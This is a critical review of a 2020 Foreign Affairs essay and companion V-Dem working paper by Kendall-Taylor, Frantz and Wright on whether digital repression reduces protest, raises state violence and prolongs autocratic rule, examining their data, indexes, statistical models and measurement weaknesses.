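# Digital repression and protest in autocracies: the findings of Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright

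## The essay's claims and the data behind them

Digital repression is the use of new technologies, mainly the internet, social media and artificial intelligence (AI), to repress citizens and keep political control. A government that cuts off the internet during a demonstration practises it, and so does one that runs software over millions of posts to find its critics. Democracies do some of this too, but autocracies do more. (An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a country whose rulers do not owe their position to free and fair elections.)

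In *The Digital Dictators*, an essay published in the magazine Foreign Affairs in February 2020, the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright argued that digital technologies strengthen dictators. Kendall-Taylor worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Frantz at Michigan State University and Wright at Pennsylvania State University. Many analysts had once expected these technologies to weaken dictators, because citizens would learn more and find it easier to organise. That hope peaked in the early 2010s, when social media helped protesters bring down long-ruling leaders in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen.

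The essay is for general readers and presents its conclusions with averages and counts but no statistical models. The models, which readers need to check the essay, appeared a month later in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, a working paper by the same three people (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020). The Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) in Gothenburg, which also supplies much of the data, published the working paper. It does not check or endorse the papers in this series.

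Kendall-Taylor and colleagues make three empirical claims about autocracies in the essay:

- Autocracies that use digital repression run a lower risk of protest, and a lower risk that protest will grow into a large, sustained movement like Thailand's "red shirt" protests of 2010.
- Dictatorships that increase digital repression also tend to increase violence offline, particularly torture and the killing of opponents.
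- Autocracies that rely heavily on digital repression last longer.

The working paper supports some of these claims better than others. Its authors call their result on survival small and statistically insignificant. In the essay, they also associate digital tools with a higher risk that fragile democracies will slide towards autocracy. They cite their own research for this, but the working paper does not test it.

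### Why protest

Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright focus on protest because it now brings down more dictatorships than coups do. Of the 198 autocratic regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third and protest about 16 percent. Between 2001 and 2017, coups accounted for only about 9 percent of collapses and protest for 23 percent. Rulers who feared coups used to overpay their security services or rotate officials so that none could build a following, but these tactics do little against mass protest.

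These percentages are shares, though, and the rate at which protest brought down regimes barely changed. Sixteen percent of 198 is about 32 regimes in 55 years, and the recent 23 percent is, by the essay's count, ten regimes in 18 years. Both work out to a little more than one regime every two years. Protest became the larger danger mostly because coups declined, from ending more than one regime a year to ending roughly one every four years.

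In the essay, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright count 19 autocracies removed by elections and ten by protest. In the paper they describe the two as tied, and they do not explain the difference. They say that many of these elections took place amid mass protest, as in Guinea in 2010. That is a fair point, but their description of protest as the primary threat depends on it.

Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright write in both the essay and the paper that 60 percent of dictatorships faced at least one protest of 50 or more people between 2000 and 2017. According to the paper's appendix, 94 percent of regimes did. The share of country-years with a protest is 58 percent, where a country-year is one country in one year, the unit used in the tests. The 60 percent figure therefore appears to be the share of country-years, mislabeled as the share of dictatorships. If anything, the correction helps their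 argument, since it means that almost every autocracy has to deal with protest sooner or later.

### How digital repression is supposed to work

The causal argument begins with the point that software lets a small staff do much of the surveillance that once required a very large one. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 regular employees and between 500,000 and two million informants, in a country of about 16 million people. Most dictatorships cannot build a comparable force, because recruiting, training and keeping the loyalty of so many people takes years. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues cite one security agent or informant for every 5,090 citizens in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, and one for every 10,000 in Chad under Hissène Habré.

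Cheaper surveillance changes whom the state punishes. A government that does not know who its opponents are tends to use violence at random, which angers people who had stayed out of politics. This violence can strengthen the opposition and drive members of the elite to defect. If the government has read the organisers' messages, it can arrest only the organisers, so there is less backlash. Many people change what they post once they assume that someone is reading it, so the government never needs to arrest them. If a crowd gathers anyway, the government can shut down the internet to stop protesters from coordinating or broadcasting, as Iran's did in November 2019.

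Governments can also buy these tools from abroad, so Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright think their argument applies well beyond China. They report that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, had installed surveillance technology in more than a dozen authoritarian countries, and that Israeli companies had sold espionage software to governments including those of Angola, Bahrain and Kazakhstan. American firms had exported facial recognition technology to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Officials from several African autocracies had travelled to China for training in what their hosts called "cyberspace management".

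If all of this holds, there should be fewer protests, and if protest is now the main way that dictatorships end, they should also last longer. The prediction about violence is less obvious, because a government that has prevented protests has less need of torture but can also better identify whom to target.

Cambodia is the essay's main example. After a fraudulent election in July 2013, thousands of people demanded a new vote. The government used force against them and tightened its control of the internet. An internet provider temporarily blocked Facebook that August, and in December the authorities in Siem Reap province closed more than 40 internet cafés. In late 2014 the government set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet, and in late 2015 a new law gave the government broad power over telecommunications. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017.

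The timing only partly fits this account. According to Frantz and colleagues, the movement began to fade by July 2014, before the Cyber War Team or the law existed. The government was also beating protesters off the streets in the same months. Separating the effect of the blocked websites from that of the police requires data on many countries over many years, rather than a single case.

### Three data sets

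The data on digital repression come from the Digital Society Project, a survey of V-Dem's network of country experts. Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Society Survey Codebook*, describe a typical expert as a scholar or professional with deep knowledge of a country, and usually a citizen or resident of it. Five or more experts normally answer each question for each country. A statistical model combines their answers into one score per country and year, allowing for disagreement and error. The ratings go back to 2000, but the project began only in 2018, according to the Digital Society Project's *The Project*. The experts therefore rated nearly all the relevant years retrospectively.

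Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright take their protest data from the Mass Mobilization Project, which covers 162 countries and is funded by the Political Instability Task Force, a body that the CIA funds. Clark and Regan (2015), in *Mass Mobilization Data Project Codebook and User's Manual*, define a protest as a gathering of 50 or more people who make a demand of their own government. The project's coders find these events in news reports, so it counts only protests that the press covered. They start by searching the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Christian Science Monitor and the Times of London for the terms "protest", "demonstration", "riot" and "mass mobilization". If a country yields fewer than 100 articles in a year, they add regional papers and then wire services. They exclude election rallies, armed attacks by rebels, clashes between communities and strikes that concern only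 a private employer.

The third source, which Frantz and Wright helped to build, records when autocracies begin and end. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) define a regime by its basic formal and informal rules about which group leaders can come from and who has a say in choosing them and in making policy. A regime in this sense can outlive its leader. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak took over from inside the same circle, and the regime continued. In Iran, by contrast, the 1979 revolution replaced one autocratic regime with another, with no democracy in between.

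The original data cover 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010, in countries of more than a million people. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright extended them to 2017 for their tests. Geddes and colleagues found that more than half of all regime breakdowns since the Second World War led to a new autocracy. In the tests, "regime collapse" therefore means that a particular group lost power, whether or not democracy followed.

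### The two indexes

The authors combined six of the Digital Society Project's questions about what governments do online into one score, the digital repression index. They built a second index from four questions about digital capacity, meaning a government's technical ability to filter, shut down or regulate the internet, whether or not it does so. The last column of the table gives each question's correlation with its index. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they have no linear relation.

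| Index | Item | What the experts rate | Correlation with index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital repression | Social media censorship | How much political content the government deletes or filters | 0.908 |
| Digital repression | Social media monitoring | How much political content the government watches | 0.910 |
| Digital repression | Social media shutdown | How often the government closes off the platforms | 0.855 |
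| Digital repression | Internet shutdown | How often the government cuts domestic access | 0.919 |
| Digital repression | Internet filtering | How often the government blocks political information on websites | 0.898 |
| Digital repression | State-controlled alternatives | How much people use platforms that the state controls | 0.806 |
| Digital capacity | Cyber security | Whether staff and resources can limit harm from cyber attacks | 0.784 |
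| Digital capacity | Shutdown capacity | How much of domestic access the government could cut | 0.707 |
| Digital capacity | Filtering capacity | Whether the government could block websites if it chose | 0.875 |
| Digital capacity | Regulation capacity | Whether staff and resources suffice to regulate online content | 0.851 |

The answers are on scales with fixed steps. The scale for internet shutdowns, for instance, runs from 0 (shutting down access is regular practice) to 4 (it never or almost never happens). The index reverses the direction, so a higher score means more repression. To build it, the authors rescaled all six items to have an average of 0 and the same spread, then added them with equal weight.

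They report a reliability of 0.943 for the result. This is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely a set of items moves together. For items on a common scale the formula is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. With six items, an alpha of 0.943 implies an average correlation of about 0.73. In plain words, a government that scores high on one kind of digital repression nearly always scores high on the others, so a single number loses little. The capacity index has an alpha of 0.818, which with four items implies an average correlation of about 0.53. Its parts hang together more loosely.

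A high alpha does not show that the ratings are right, because experts who answered every question from one general impression of a government would also produce one.

A government may censor little simply because it does not know how, so Frantz and colleagues use the capacity index to hold ability constant and examine what difference using the tools makes. The two indexes have a correlation of only 0.42, which indicates that they measure different things. Dictatorships average 0.79 on repression and democracies −0.51, a wider gap than on capacity, where the averages are 0.39 and −0.11. The researchers point to Eritrea and Tajikistan, which repress more online than their technical ability would suggest, probably because shutting down the internet takes little skill.

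### No questions about AI

The authors include AI in their definition of digital repression and call AI surveillance the most significant development in the field. They discuss China at length, describing facial recognition at neighbourhood gates in Xinjiang, where the government had detained more than a million Uighurs, and the emerging "social credit" scores that reward or punish citizens for their conduct. They also discuss spyware.

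None of the ten items covers any of this, and neither does the rest of the survey, even in the 2026 edition of the codebook by Mechkova and colleagues. The item on social media monitoring comes closest, but an expert would give the same rating whether software or people read the posts, and the item doesn't cover street cameras. The index also omits two of the essay's other themes, the spreading of false information by governments and the arrest of people for what they post, although the survey has questions on both.

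The omission affects the rankings. The essay describes China as the leading player in digital repression, but China ranks eighth on the authors' index when scores are averaged over each regime's years between 2000 and 2017. It comes behind North Korea, Turkmenistan, Tunisia's pre-2011 regime, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Myanmar and the United Arab Emirates. South Sudan's average covers only the years since 2011, and because digital repression was rising everywhere, this raises its score a little relative to China's. Even so, an index that ranks South Sudan above China is mostly measuring blocked websites and internet shutdowns, and the statistical results are about those.

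## What the tests found on protest, and how far the data can be trusted

Frantz and colleagues tested the link between digital repression and protest using 960 country-years of data from 88 autocratic regimes in 75 countries between 2001 and 2017. When a regime's score on the digital repression index rises, protest tends to fall the following year. The direction of this relationship was the same in nearly every version of the test they tried, but its size varied widely, and errors in the data could produce some or all of it.

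### Comparing a regime with itself

The main tests compare each country with itself in different years, so traits that stay fixed within a country can't account for the results. In a pooled comparison of Saudi Arabia, which has a high digital repression score, and Zambia, which has a low one, any difference in protest could come from oil money, history or many other things.

Factors that change over time do not drop out, so the researchers control for several of them: digital capacity, population, the age of the regime, years since the last protest, and use of domestic online media. They also include a time trend because protest and digital repression were both rising.

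Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright match each year's protests with the previous year's digital repression because protests can lower repression within the same year, as they did in Tunisia in 2011. Digital repression there fell sharply after protesters overthrew Ben Ali. Experts rate a whole calendar year at once, so they gave Tunisia a much lower score for 2011 than for 2010. Without a lag, the large protests of 2011 would appear to have taken place under low repression. The lag pairs them with the high score of 2010.

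### The main result

In the main model, a one-unit increase in the index is associated with a 4 to 6 percentage point lower chance of any protest in the next year. The chance in an average year is 58 percent.

A second test uses the number of protests. The average is 23 a year, but a few country-years have so many that they would dominate the results. Frantz and colleagues therefore compress the count:

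T = √(log(C + 1))

where C is the number of protests and log is the natural logarithm. One more unit of digital repression lowers T by 0.071. The average of T is 0.82, which corresponds to about 0.96 protests. Subtracting 0.071 gives 0.749, or about 0.75 protests, so the fall is roughly a fifth. The paper's text describes the result as a "6 to 10 percent decrease in protest", but those figures are hundredths of a point on the compressed scale. In actual protests the estimated effect is larger than the wording suggests.

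The effect of digital repression on whether any protest happens weakens over the period, while its effect on the number of protests grows. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps governments became less able to prevent every protest but better at stopping one from leading to more. That would fit the essay's claim about large, sustained movements, although a count of protests doesn't show how many people came to each.

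### How much depends on the method

The main model is a kernel estimator, a machine-learning method that does not assume straight-line relationships. The appendix reports many alternative models. In the table, "significant" means that if there were no real effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero less than 5 percent of the time (p < 0.05).

| Outcome | Model | Comparison | Estimate for one unit | Significant? |
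|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any protest | Kernel (main model) | Within-regime | −0.05 | Yes |
| Any protest | Ordinary linear regression | Pooled | −0.13 | Yes |
| Any protest | Linear, regime and year fixed effects | Within-regime | −0.35 | Yes |
| Any protest | Probit with regime averages | Within-regime | −1.14 | No (p = 0.053) |
| Any protest | Conditional logit | Within-regime | −1.70 | No (p = 0.080) |
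| Number of protests | Kernel (main model) | Within-regime | −0.07 | Yes |
| Number of protests | Negative binomial with regime averages | Within-regime | −0.48 | No |

Only the first three estimates are changes in probability, so only they can be compared directly. They differ by a factor of seven, from −0.05 to −0.35. The smallest effect would lower the chance of protest from 58 to 53 percent, which a government might not notice, while the largest would lower it to 23 percent, which would transform the country's politics. The largest estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a reduction of about 1 percentage point to a reduction of about 68.

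Part of the gap probably comes from the kernel method, which penalises complicated fits and so pulls estimates towards zero. Frantz and colleagues also tried models that also account for whether there was a protest the year before. Based on these, they suggest that the true effect may lie between about −0.1 and −0.3, a range that excludes their headline estimate.

They also added 20 variables, one at a time, to check for confounders, which are factors that affect both digital repression and protest. In a model that partly pools regimes, the result held with each of them. In the stricter model with regime and year fixed effects, it lost statistical significance when they added trade or judicial independence. The estimates stayed large in both cases, so the loss of significance looks more like a result of limited information than a sign that the effect disappeared.

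Every estimate in the table is negative, which is somewhat reassuring. But they all come from the same 960 country-years, so an error in the data would affect all of them.

### Whether the index matches other records

Frantz and colleagues compared their index with three outside sources and found only weak correlations: 0.25 with a count of internet shutdowns by Philip Howard and colleagues, 0.20 with another by Jan Rydzak, and 0.17 with the OpenNet Initiative's scores for the filtering of political websites. The experts' ratings of shutdowns alone correlate no more strongly.

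They attribute the mismatch to scope. The outside counts include many local shutdowns, such as those in Kashmir, while the experts rate the country as a whole and probably think mainly of the capital and other big cities, where protest most threatens a regime. The outside sources also barely agree with one another (the highest correlation between any two is 0.24), so the mismatch does not show that the experts are wrong.

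The researchers also added two of the outside sources to the index and found that the protest results held. This is a weak test because six of the eight items in the enlarged index are the original ones, and the new scores track the old ones closely.

Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler (2023), in *Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis?*, compared V-Dem's shutdown ratings with two other sources for 325 country-years between 2016 and 2020, democracies included. The sources were Freedom House, which also relies on experts, and Access Now, a digital rights group that confirms individual shutdowns through volunteers, internet companies and the media. V-Dem's experts reported at least some shutdown in 43 percent of cases, Freedom House in 27 percent and Access Now in 18 percent. In 19 percent of cases, only V-Dem reported one.

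Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler think V-Dem's experts sometimes report shutdowns that did not happen and sometimes know of ones that the other sources missed. They think the experts are more prone to false alarms but better at catching censorship in very repressive countries, particularly in the Middle East and Central Asia, where outsiders can verify little. Some of the disagreement between the sources comes from how the two researchers converted V-Dem's five-step scale into a yes or no. When they treated "rarely" as a no, agreement rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across their comparisons.

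The protest tests depend more on the experts detecting changes within a country than on their ranking countries correctly. Only about 18.5 percent of the index's variation is within regimes, and the rest is stable differences between them. Many regimes' scores hardly change in 17 years, so the within-regime results depend heavily on the few whose scores do.

If the 18.5 percent is a share of variance, as such figures usually are, a regime's score typically differs from its own average by only about a third of a unit. The full-unit change used for the headline number would then be very large for a single regime, and a typical change would go with a fall of less than 2 percentage points in the chance of protest.

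Small changes are also the hardest to measure. Mechkova and colleagues warn that where fewer than five experts rate a country, one expert's opinion can move the score more than real changes in conditions do, and they advise against using scores based on three or fewer experts. They publish an uncertainty range with every score so that users can judge whether a change is real. Frantz and colleagues built their index from only the best estimate of each score, which leaves this uncertainty out of the regressions. Random errors mostly make the estimated effect less precise and smaller than it really is. Errors related to protest are a more serious problem because they can make an effect appear where there is none.

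### What the experts remember

Experts gave nearly all of these ratings years after the fact. An expert rating in 2018 how closely a government watched social media in 2006 may remember much better that there were few protests in 2007, and conclude that control must have been tight. Enough guesses like this would link high repression to low protest even if repression had no effect. Conversely, an expert who remembers an uprising may recall the years before it as especially harsh, which would hide a real effect of repression on protest.

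Weidmann (2024), in *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators*, studied a related problem using individual V-Dem ratings and the dates experts gave them. He found that dramatic events shortly before those dates affect experts' ratings of earlier years. The effect is small and appears mainly in questions directly related to the event. That is fairly good news for the index, though several of its questions are directly related to events such as a government blocking Facebook in response to a mass protest.

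*Hindsight bias in expert surveys* reports that V-Dem's experts disagree with one another significantly more about the years before a major crisis of democracy than about comparable years without one, yet are about as confident in their answers. These crises differ from protests in a dictatorship, but they pose a similar difficulty for experts, who have to judge a period while knowing how it ended.

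V-Dem's defenders also have evidence. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts to test whether pessimism about democracy worldwide leads them to rate their own countries lower. Half of the experts, chosen at random, answered a question about world trends before the questions about their own country. This made them rate the trend in local restaurant quality 8 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other half did. They rated the trend in local democracy 4 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

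Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep the two subjects apart. This is encouraging, but the margin of error on the democracy question runs from 11 points lower to 2 points higher, so the effect could be as large as the one on restaurants. The experiment also concerned general pessimism, not memories of particular protests.

Rechecking old ratings is a difficult way to settle the matter. Maerz and Weidmann point out in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)* that V-Dem's experts do not record the facts behind their scores. If a country's monitoring score rose in 2009, nobody can look up which facts the experts relied on.

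### Protests that never reach the newspapers

A more serious weakness is that the protest data include only events that journalists reported, and digital repression can stop the reports as well as the protests. If a government cuts off the internet, videos of a march may never reach a foreign correspondent. The repression index would then rise and the protest count would fall, even if just as many people marched.

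The press misses nearly all protests in some autocracies. *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy* (2022) compares sources on more than 3,100 protests in three Chinese megacities. Social media captured 115 times as many protests as English-language international news and 74 times as many as domestic news. Zhang, Lu and Bai report that news media accounts on Weibo, the Chinese social media platform, covered 6.3 percent of a large set of protests found there, and government accounts covered 0.4 percent.

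Undercounting alone would not produce the within-regime result for the number of protests. If newspapers always report one protest in a hundred, a real fall still shows up as a fall. But the result could arise if newspapers report a smaller share of protests when digital repression rises. One more unit of digital repression is estimated to reduce the number of protests by about a fifth at the average, so losing only a fifth of the usual press reports would account for the whole effect. None of the 20 variables that Frantz and colleagues added measures press freedom or the amount of news coverage.

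There is good evidence that repression changes what newspapers print. Zakharov, in *Political cycles of media repression*, found that the harassment of journalists in Russia follows the calendar of local elections and changes how the media report on incumbents. But he also found, using surveys rather than press reports of protest, that media repression greatly reduces the threat of anti-government protest. Because the study covers repression of journalists rather than internet users, it only indirectly supports the claim that digital repression works.

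The protest project's coders begin with foreign newspapers, which are harder for a dictator to censor but have biases too. According to Good Authority's *News coverage of civil conflict is biased in both democracies and autocracies*, coverage of the Libyan civil war favoured the incumbent in newspapers from non-democracies and leaned towards the opposition in those from democracies. The coders add regional papers for some countries and years, so the biases in the data may vary by country and year.

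Social media posts cannot easily replace news reports. The comparison of Chinese sources found that censorship affected posts less than many people assume, except when the protests were against the regime itself, and those protests matter most here. *Protest Event Analysis Under Conditions of Limited Press Freedom* adds that journalists' reports may still give better information about each event.

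### Cambodia and the direction of cause

Even with perfect data, it would be hard to tell what caused what. Cambodia had 36 protests in 2014 and one in 2017, and Kendall-Taylor and colleagues write that the movement fizzled out "partly as a result" of the government's digital controls. Their estimates suggest that the controls played only a small part. At −0.071 per unit on the compressed scale, one more unit of digital repression would reduce a country's protests from 36 to about 27. A fall from 36 to one would take about 15 units, but the averages of all the regimes in the study, from the least repressive to North Korea, span only about four. Even with the larger estimate from the negative binomial model, it would take more than seven.

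Something else must explain most of the decline. Police violence is one possible cause, but protest waves also end by themselves as people tire, win concessions or lose hope. A country at the peak of a wave will usually have fewer protests a year or two later, whatever its government does. If governments tighten their controls during the peak, the data will show repression rising and then protest falling, and the controls will seem to have caused a decline that would have happened anyway.

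Lagging repression by a year does not solve this, since the controls did come before the decline. The way Frantz and colleagues account for the previous year's protest does not solve it either. The models that do so include only whether there was any protest that year, so a year with 36 protests is treated the same as a year with one.

The tests could also be biased toward understating how well repression works. A government that expects protest, for instance before a fraudulent election, may tighten its controls in advance, so repression would precede protest without causing it. Cambodia partly fits this pattern too, since its first controls came in 2013 and protests peaked the next year.

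The main model leaves out state violence because digital repression may lead to more of it, and adjusting for it would then remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. When they added it in the appendix, the protest result held. But their measures of violence focus on abuses such as torture and political killings, and may barely capture police clearing a square with batons, which is much of what happened in Phnom Penh. To isolate the effect of digital repression, researchers would need cases in which a government tightened its digital controls for reasons unrelated to protest and left its policing unchanged.

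## What the tests found on violence and on how long autocracies last

Frantz and colleagues found that when autocracies increase digital repression, they also tend to increase torture and political killings. Their evidence that digital repression keeps regimes in power was much weaker, although the essay presents that claim with great confidence.

### Two predictions about violence

High-intensity repression is open violence, usually against well-known people or groups, such as the killing of hundreds of student demonstrators at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Low-intensity repression is subtler and includes surveillance, short detentions and the defamation suits that Singapore's government has used to bankrupt its opponents. Digital repression is one of these subtler methods, and Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright wanted to know whether governments that use more of it become more or less violent.

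Digital repression may replace violence. Violence is risky for a dictator because it can provoke a backlash and gives power to security forces that may not stay obedient. If censorship and monitoring prevent an opposition from forming, the government has less reason to take those risks.

The other possibility is that digital repression makes violence more useful. People who get around a firewall reveal how much trouble they will take to read banned news, and governments can use surveillance to identify the leaders most able to mobilise others. Targeted violence also provokes less backlash than indiscriminate violence. Frantz and colleagues cite Anita Gohdes's research on Syria, where violence was more targeted where the government monitored the internet and more indiscriminate where it could not.

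If digital repression replaces violence, violence should fall as digital repression rises. If it helps with targeting, violence should rise too.

### Comparing changes from year to year

The authors measure violence with V-Dem's physical violence index, which combines expert ratings of torture and of political killings by the government. A country's score is usually close to its score the year before, and two slow-moving series can look connected when they are not. The authors therefore compare changes instead of levels. In simplified form, their model is

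V(t) − V(t−1) = a + b × (D(t) − D(t−1)) + controls + error

where V is violence, D is digital repression and t is the year. The number b is the extra change in violence that goes with a one-unit rise in digital repression. Whatever stays constant about a regime cancels out in the subtraction.

The estimate of b is positive and significant in all five versions that Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright report. They adjusted for digital capacity and citizens' online activity, then left out the years in which regimes collapsed, and then left out civil wars. When they also accounted for how violent each regime already was, the estimate shrank to about a third of its size but stayed significant.

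This is evidence against the idea that digital repression simply replaces violence, but it doesn't show which change came first, because both take place in the same year. A government that fears losing an election might block websites and torture activists in the same month.

Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright examined the order of events with a Granger test, which checks whether past changes in one variable help predict later changes in another. The data covered 883 country-years from 77 regimes. After adjusting for the previous year's change in violence, a one-unit rise in digital repression predicts a rise of 0.067 in violence the following year, with a standard error of 0.018. Adding controls and fixed effects hardly changes this estimate.

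Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright found no significant effect of changes in violence on later changes in digital repression. But the basic estimate is 0.105 with a standard error of 0.153, so the plausible values run from about −0.19 to 0.40, and the data can't rule out a sizeable effect. The last of the four tests of this effect also seems to contain a misprint. The table gives an estimate of 0.029 and a standard error of only 0.003, which would make the effect highly significant, but the paper treats it as insignificant.

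Even a clear result would show only that digital repression came before the violence, not that it caused the violence. Blocking a website takes less time than finding, arresting and interrogating people, so a government that responds to a threat with both will often appear to start with digital repression. In the essay, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues write that the two forms of repression tend to increase together, which is a fair description of the evidence. In the paper, they make the stronger claim that digital repression escalates violence.

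### Two measures of violence that barely agree

The measures of digital repression and of violence both come from V-Dem's experts. An expert who remembers 2013 as the year of a crackdown may rate both censorship and torture as worse that year, even if only one of them got worse. Subtracting the previous year's score does not remove this error, because the error is in the change between the two years.

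Frantz and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three measures from outside V-Dem. The first, by Christopher Fariss and Keith Schnakenberg, estimates human rights protection, and the other two draw on reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. All three showed a positive and significant link, which makes it less likely that the judgments of V-Dem's experts produced the result. But the size of the link varied widely, and the measures overlap because the first incorporates the other two.

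Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright also report how well V-Dem's violence measure matches the Fariss measure. The correlation is 0.31 for levels and only 0.05 for changes from year to year, so a rise in V-Dem's measure is almost no help in predicting whether the Fariss measure rises too. Since the test is about such changes, either at least one of the measures is a poor record of what they want to study, or the two measure different things. Cope, Crabtree and Fariss (2019), in *Patterns of disagreement in indicators of state repression*, found a similar problem when they compared V-Dem with another older data set, and warn researchers to think carefully before substituting one for the other.

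The tests also do not examine whether violence was targeted. The violence index measures how much torture and killing there is but not who the victims are, so it cannot distinguish a rise in targeted violence from a rise in random violence. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright give an example of targeting from Egypt, where the government put spying software on dissidents' phones and had arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result by 2019. But the index, as they describe it, does not include arrests.

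### Longer rule since 2000

In the essay, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues call digital autocracies "far more durable" than both earlier dictatorships and present-day ones that use less technology. For the first comparison, they report that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since. For the second, they report that 37 of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had significantly higher digital repression on average than those that fell.

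Autocracies may also be lasting longer for reasons other than digital repression. In *Mimicking Democracy to Prolong Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014) had already argued that dictators had become better at using elections, legal opposition parties and legislatures to entrench themselves. In an article for Good Authority, they put the average life of an autocracy at 12 years between 1946 and 1989 and 20 years since the end of the Cold War. Both explanations could be true, but the rise in the average doesn't show how much each contributed.

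The 25-year figure may also measure something different from the ten-year one. According to the Good Authority article, the typical autocracy "has been in power for 25 years", which describes the age of regimes that still exist. If the essay uses the same figure, it may be comparing the current age of existing regimes with the full lifespan of regimes that have ended. Long rule is still plausible, because about 3.7 percent of regimes in the paper's data collapse each year, and a constant risk of that size implies an average lifespan of about 27 years.

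Timing distorts the comparison of surviving and fallen regimes. Digital repression rose throughout the period, so survivors would tend to score higher even if it did nothing for them. A regime that fell early has only low-scoring years in its average, while a survivor's average includes the later, high-scoring years. Seven of the ten regimes with the lowest averages in the paper had ended by 2005. Among them are Mexico's and Ghana's, which ended in 2000, when governments had hardly any social media to censor.

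The longer-lasting autocracies also had more digital capacity, and Frantz and colleagues warn that this probably distorts the comparison. A state that can filter the internet is likely to have competent police and tax collectors too, and these, rather than the filtering, may keep the regime in power.

### The survival tests

The paper's models deal with some of these problems. The authors relate digital repression in one year to whether the regime collapses in the next. They adjust for digital capacity, online activity, income per person, the regime's age and trends over time. They also adjust for whether a military officer leads the regime and whether an established party supports it.

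The tests cover 929 country-years but only 35 collapses. (The main text counts 41, but the authors had to leave out cases with missing data, and they do not count the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as collapses.)

| Model | Comparison | Estimate for one unit | Standard error | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Pooled | −0.0124 | 0.006 | Yes in the table, no in the text |
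| Kernel | Within-regime | −0.0038 | 0.004 | No |
| Probit | Pooled | −0.169 | 0.159 | No |
| Probit with random intercepts | Partly pooled | −0.214 | 0.238 | No |
| Probit with regime averages | Within-regime | +0.769 | 0.815 | No |

Only the two kernel estimates are changes in probability. The pooled one means that an extra unit of digital repression goes with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.2 percentage points lower (the main text gives 1.3). That sounds small, but it is a third of the baseline risk of 3.7 percent, and it accumulates. The chance of collapsing at some point in ten years is

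1 − (1 − p)^10

where p is the yearly risk. At 3.7 percent a year this comes to about 31 percent, and at 2.5 percent to about 22 percent. An effect of that size would matter a great deal to a dictator.

The paper is unclear about whether the estimate is statistically significant. The table marks it as significant, but the appendix text and the abstract's summary of the survival finding describe it as insignificant. The estimate is about twice its standard error, which is right at the usual threshold. The pooled probit models give estimates in the same direction, but these fall well short of significance.

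The pooled estimate also looks too large to come from preventing protest alone. By the essay's count, protest caused 23 percent of collapses, or about 0.85 percentage points of the 3.7 percent yearly risk. Preventing all of these collapses would lower the risk by less than the estimated 1.2-point reduction from one unit of digital repression. Digital repression might also help rulers survive elections or watch disloyal officials, but fixed differences between regimes could produce the same estimate.

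The within-regime comparison removes those differences, and most of the estimated effect disappears. The remaining estimate, −0.0038, is not distinguishable from zero. It would mean that an extra unit of digital repression lowers the ten-year risk of collapse only from 31 to about 29 percent. In the probit with regime averages, the sign is reversed, and more digital repression is associated with more collapse. Frantz and colleagues put little weight on this model because it estimates too many parameters from too few collapses, and its huge standard error suggests they are right.

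These results don't rule out that digital repression helps dictators stay in power. The margin of error around the within-regime kernel estimate runs from a reduction of about 1.16 points in the risk of collapse to an increase of about 0.4. That range narrowly excludes the pooled estimate, a reduction of 1.24 points, but includes reductions nearly as large. When the authors looked only at transitions to democracy, which make up 26 of the 35 collapses, all three probit estimates were negative, though again insignificant. Digital repression may also have effects that offset each other. If it reduces protest but increases state violence, which often backfires and raises the risk of collapse, the net benefit to the regime could be small. The estimate becomes slightly stronger when the authors hold violence constant, but it remains insignificant.

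### A short period with few collapses

Frantz and colleagues conclude in the appendix that their results "offer little support" for the idea that digital repression stabilises autocracies. They argue that 17 years of data with 35 collapses is too little to detect a consistent pattern. This is a good reason not to treat the result as proof that digital repression has no effect.

However, they go on to argue that doubling the data would roughly halve the standard error of the pooled probit estimate and make the estimate significant. This is a mistake. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so doubling the data reduces them by only about 30 percent. The estimate would need around three and a half times as much data to become significant, assuming it stayed the same as new cases were added. They also suggest that a sample from 1990 to 2020 would make many of the pooled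 estimates significant. That is less than double the years, and the earliest would add little digital repression because there was hardly any internet. More data also would not correct the pooled model's main weakness, which is that it does not account for fixed differences between regimes.

### What the authors told general readers

The essay mentions none of these doubts. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues write that their analysis shows that autocracies that use digital repression heavily are "among the most durable". That is defensible as a description of the raw averages. But they also write that AI and other innovations have "indisputably strengthened the grip of authoritarian regimes", and their tests, published a month later, do not support such certainty.

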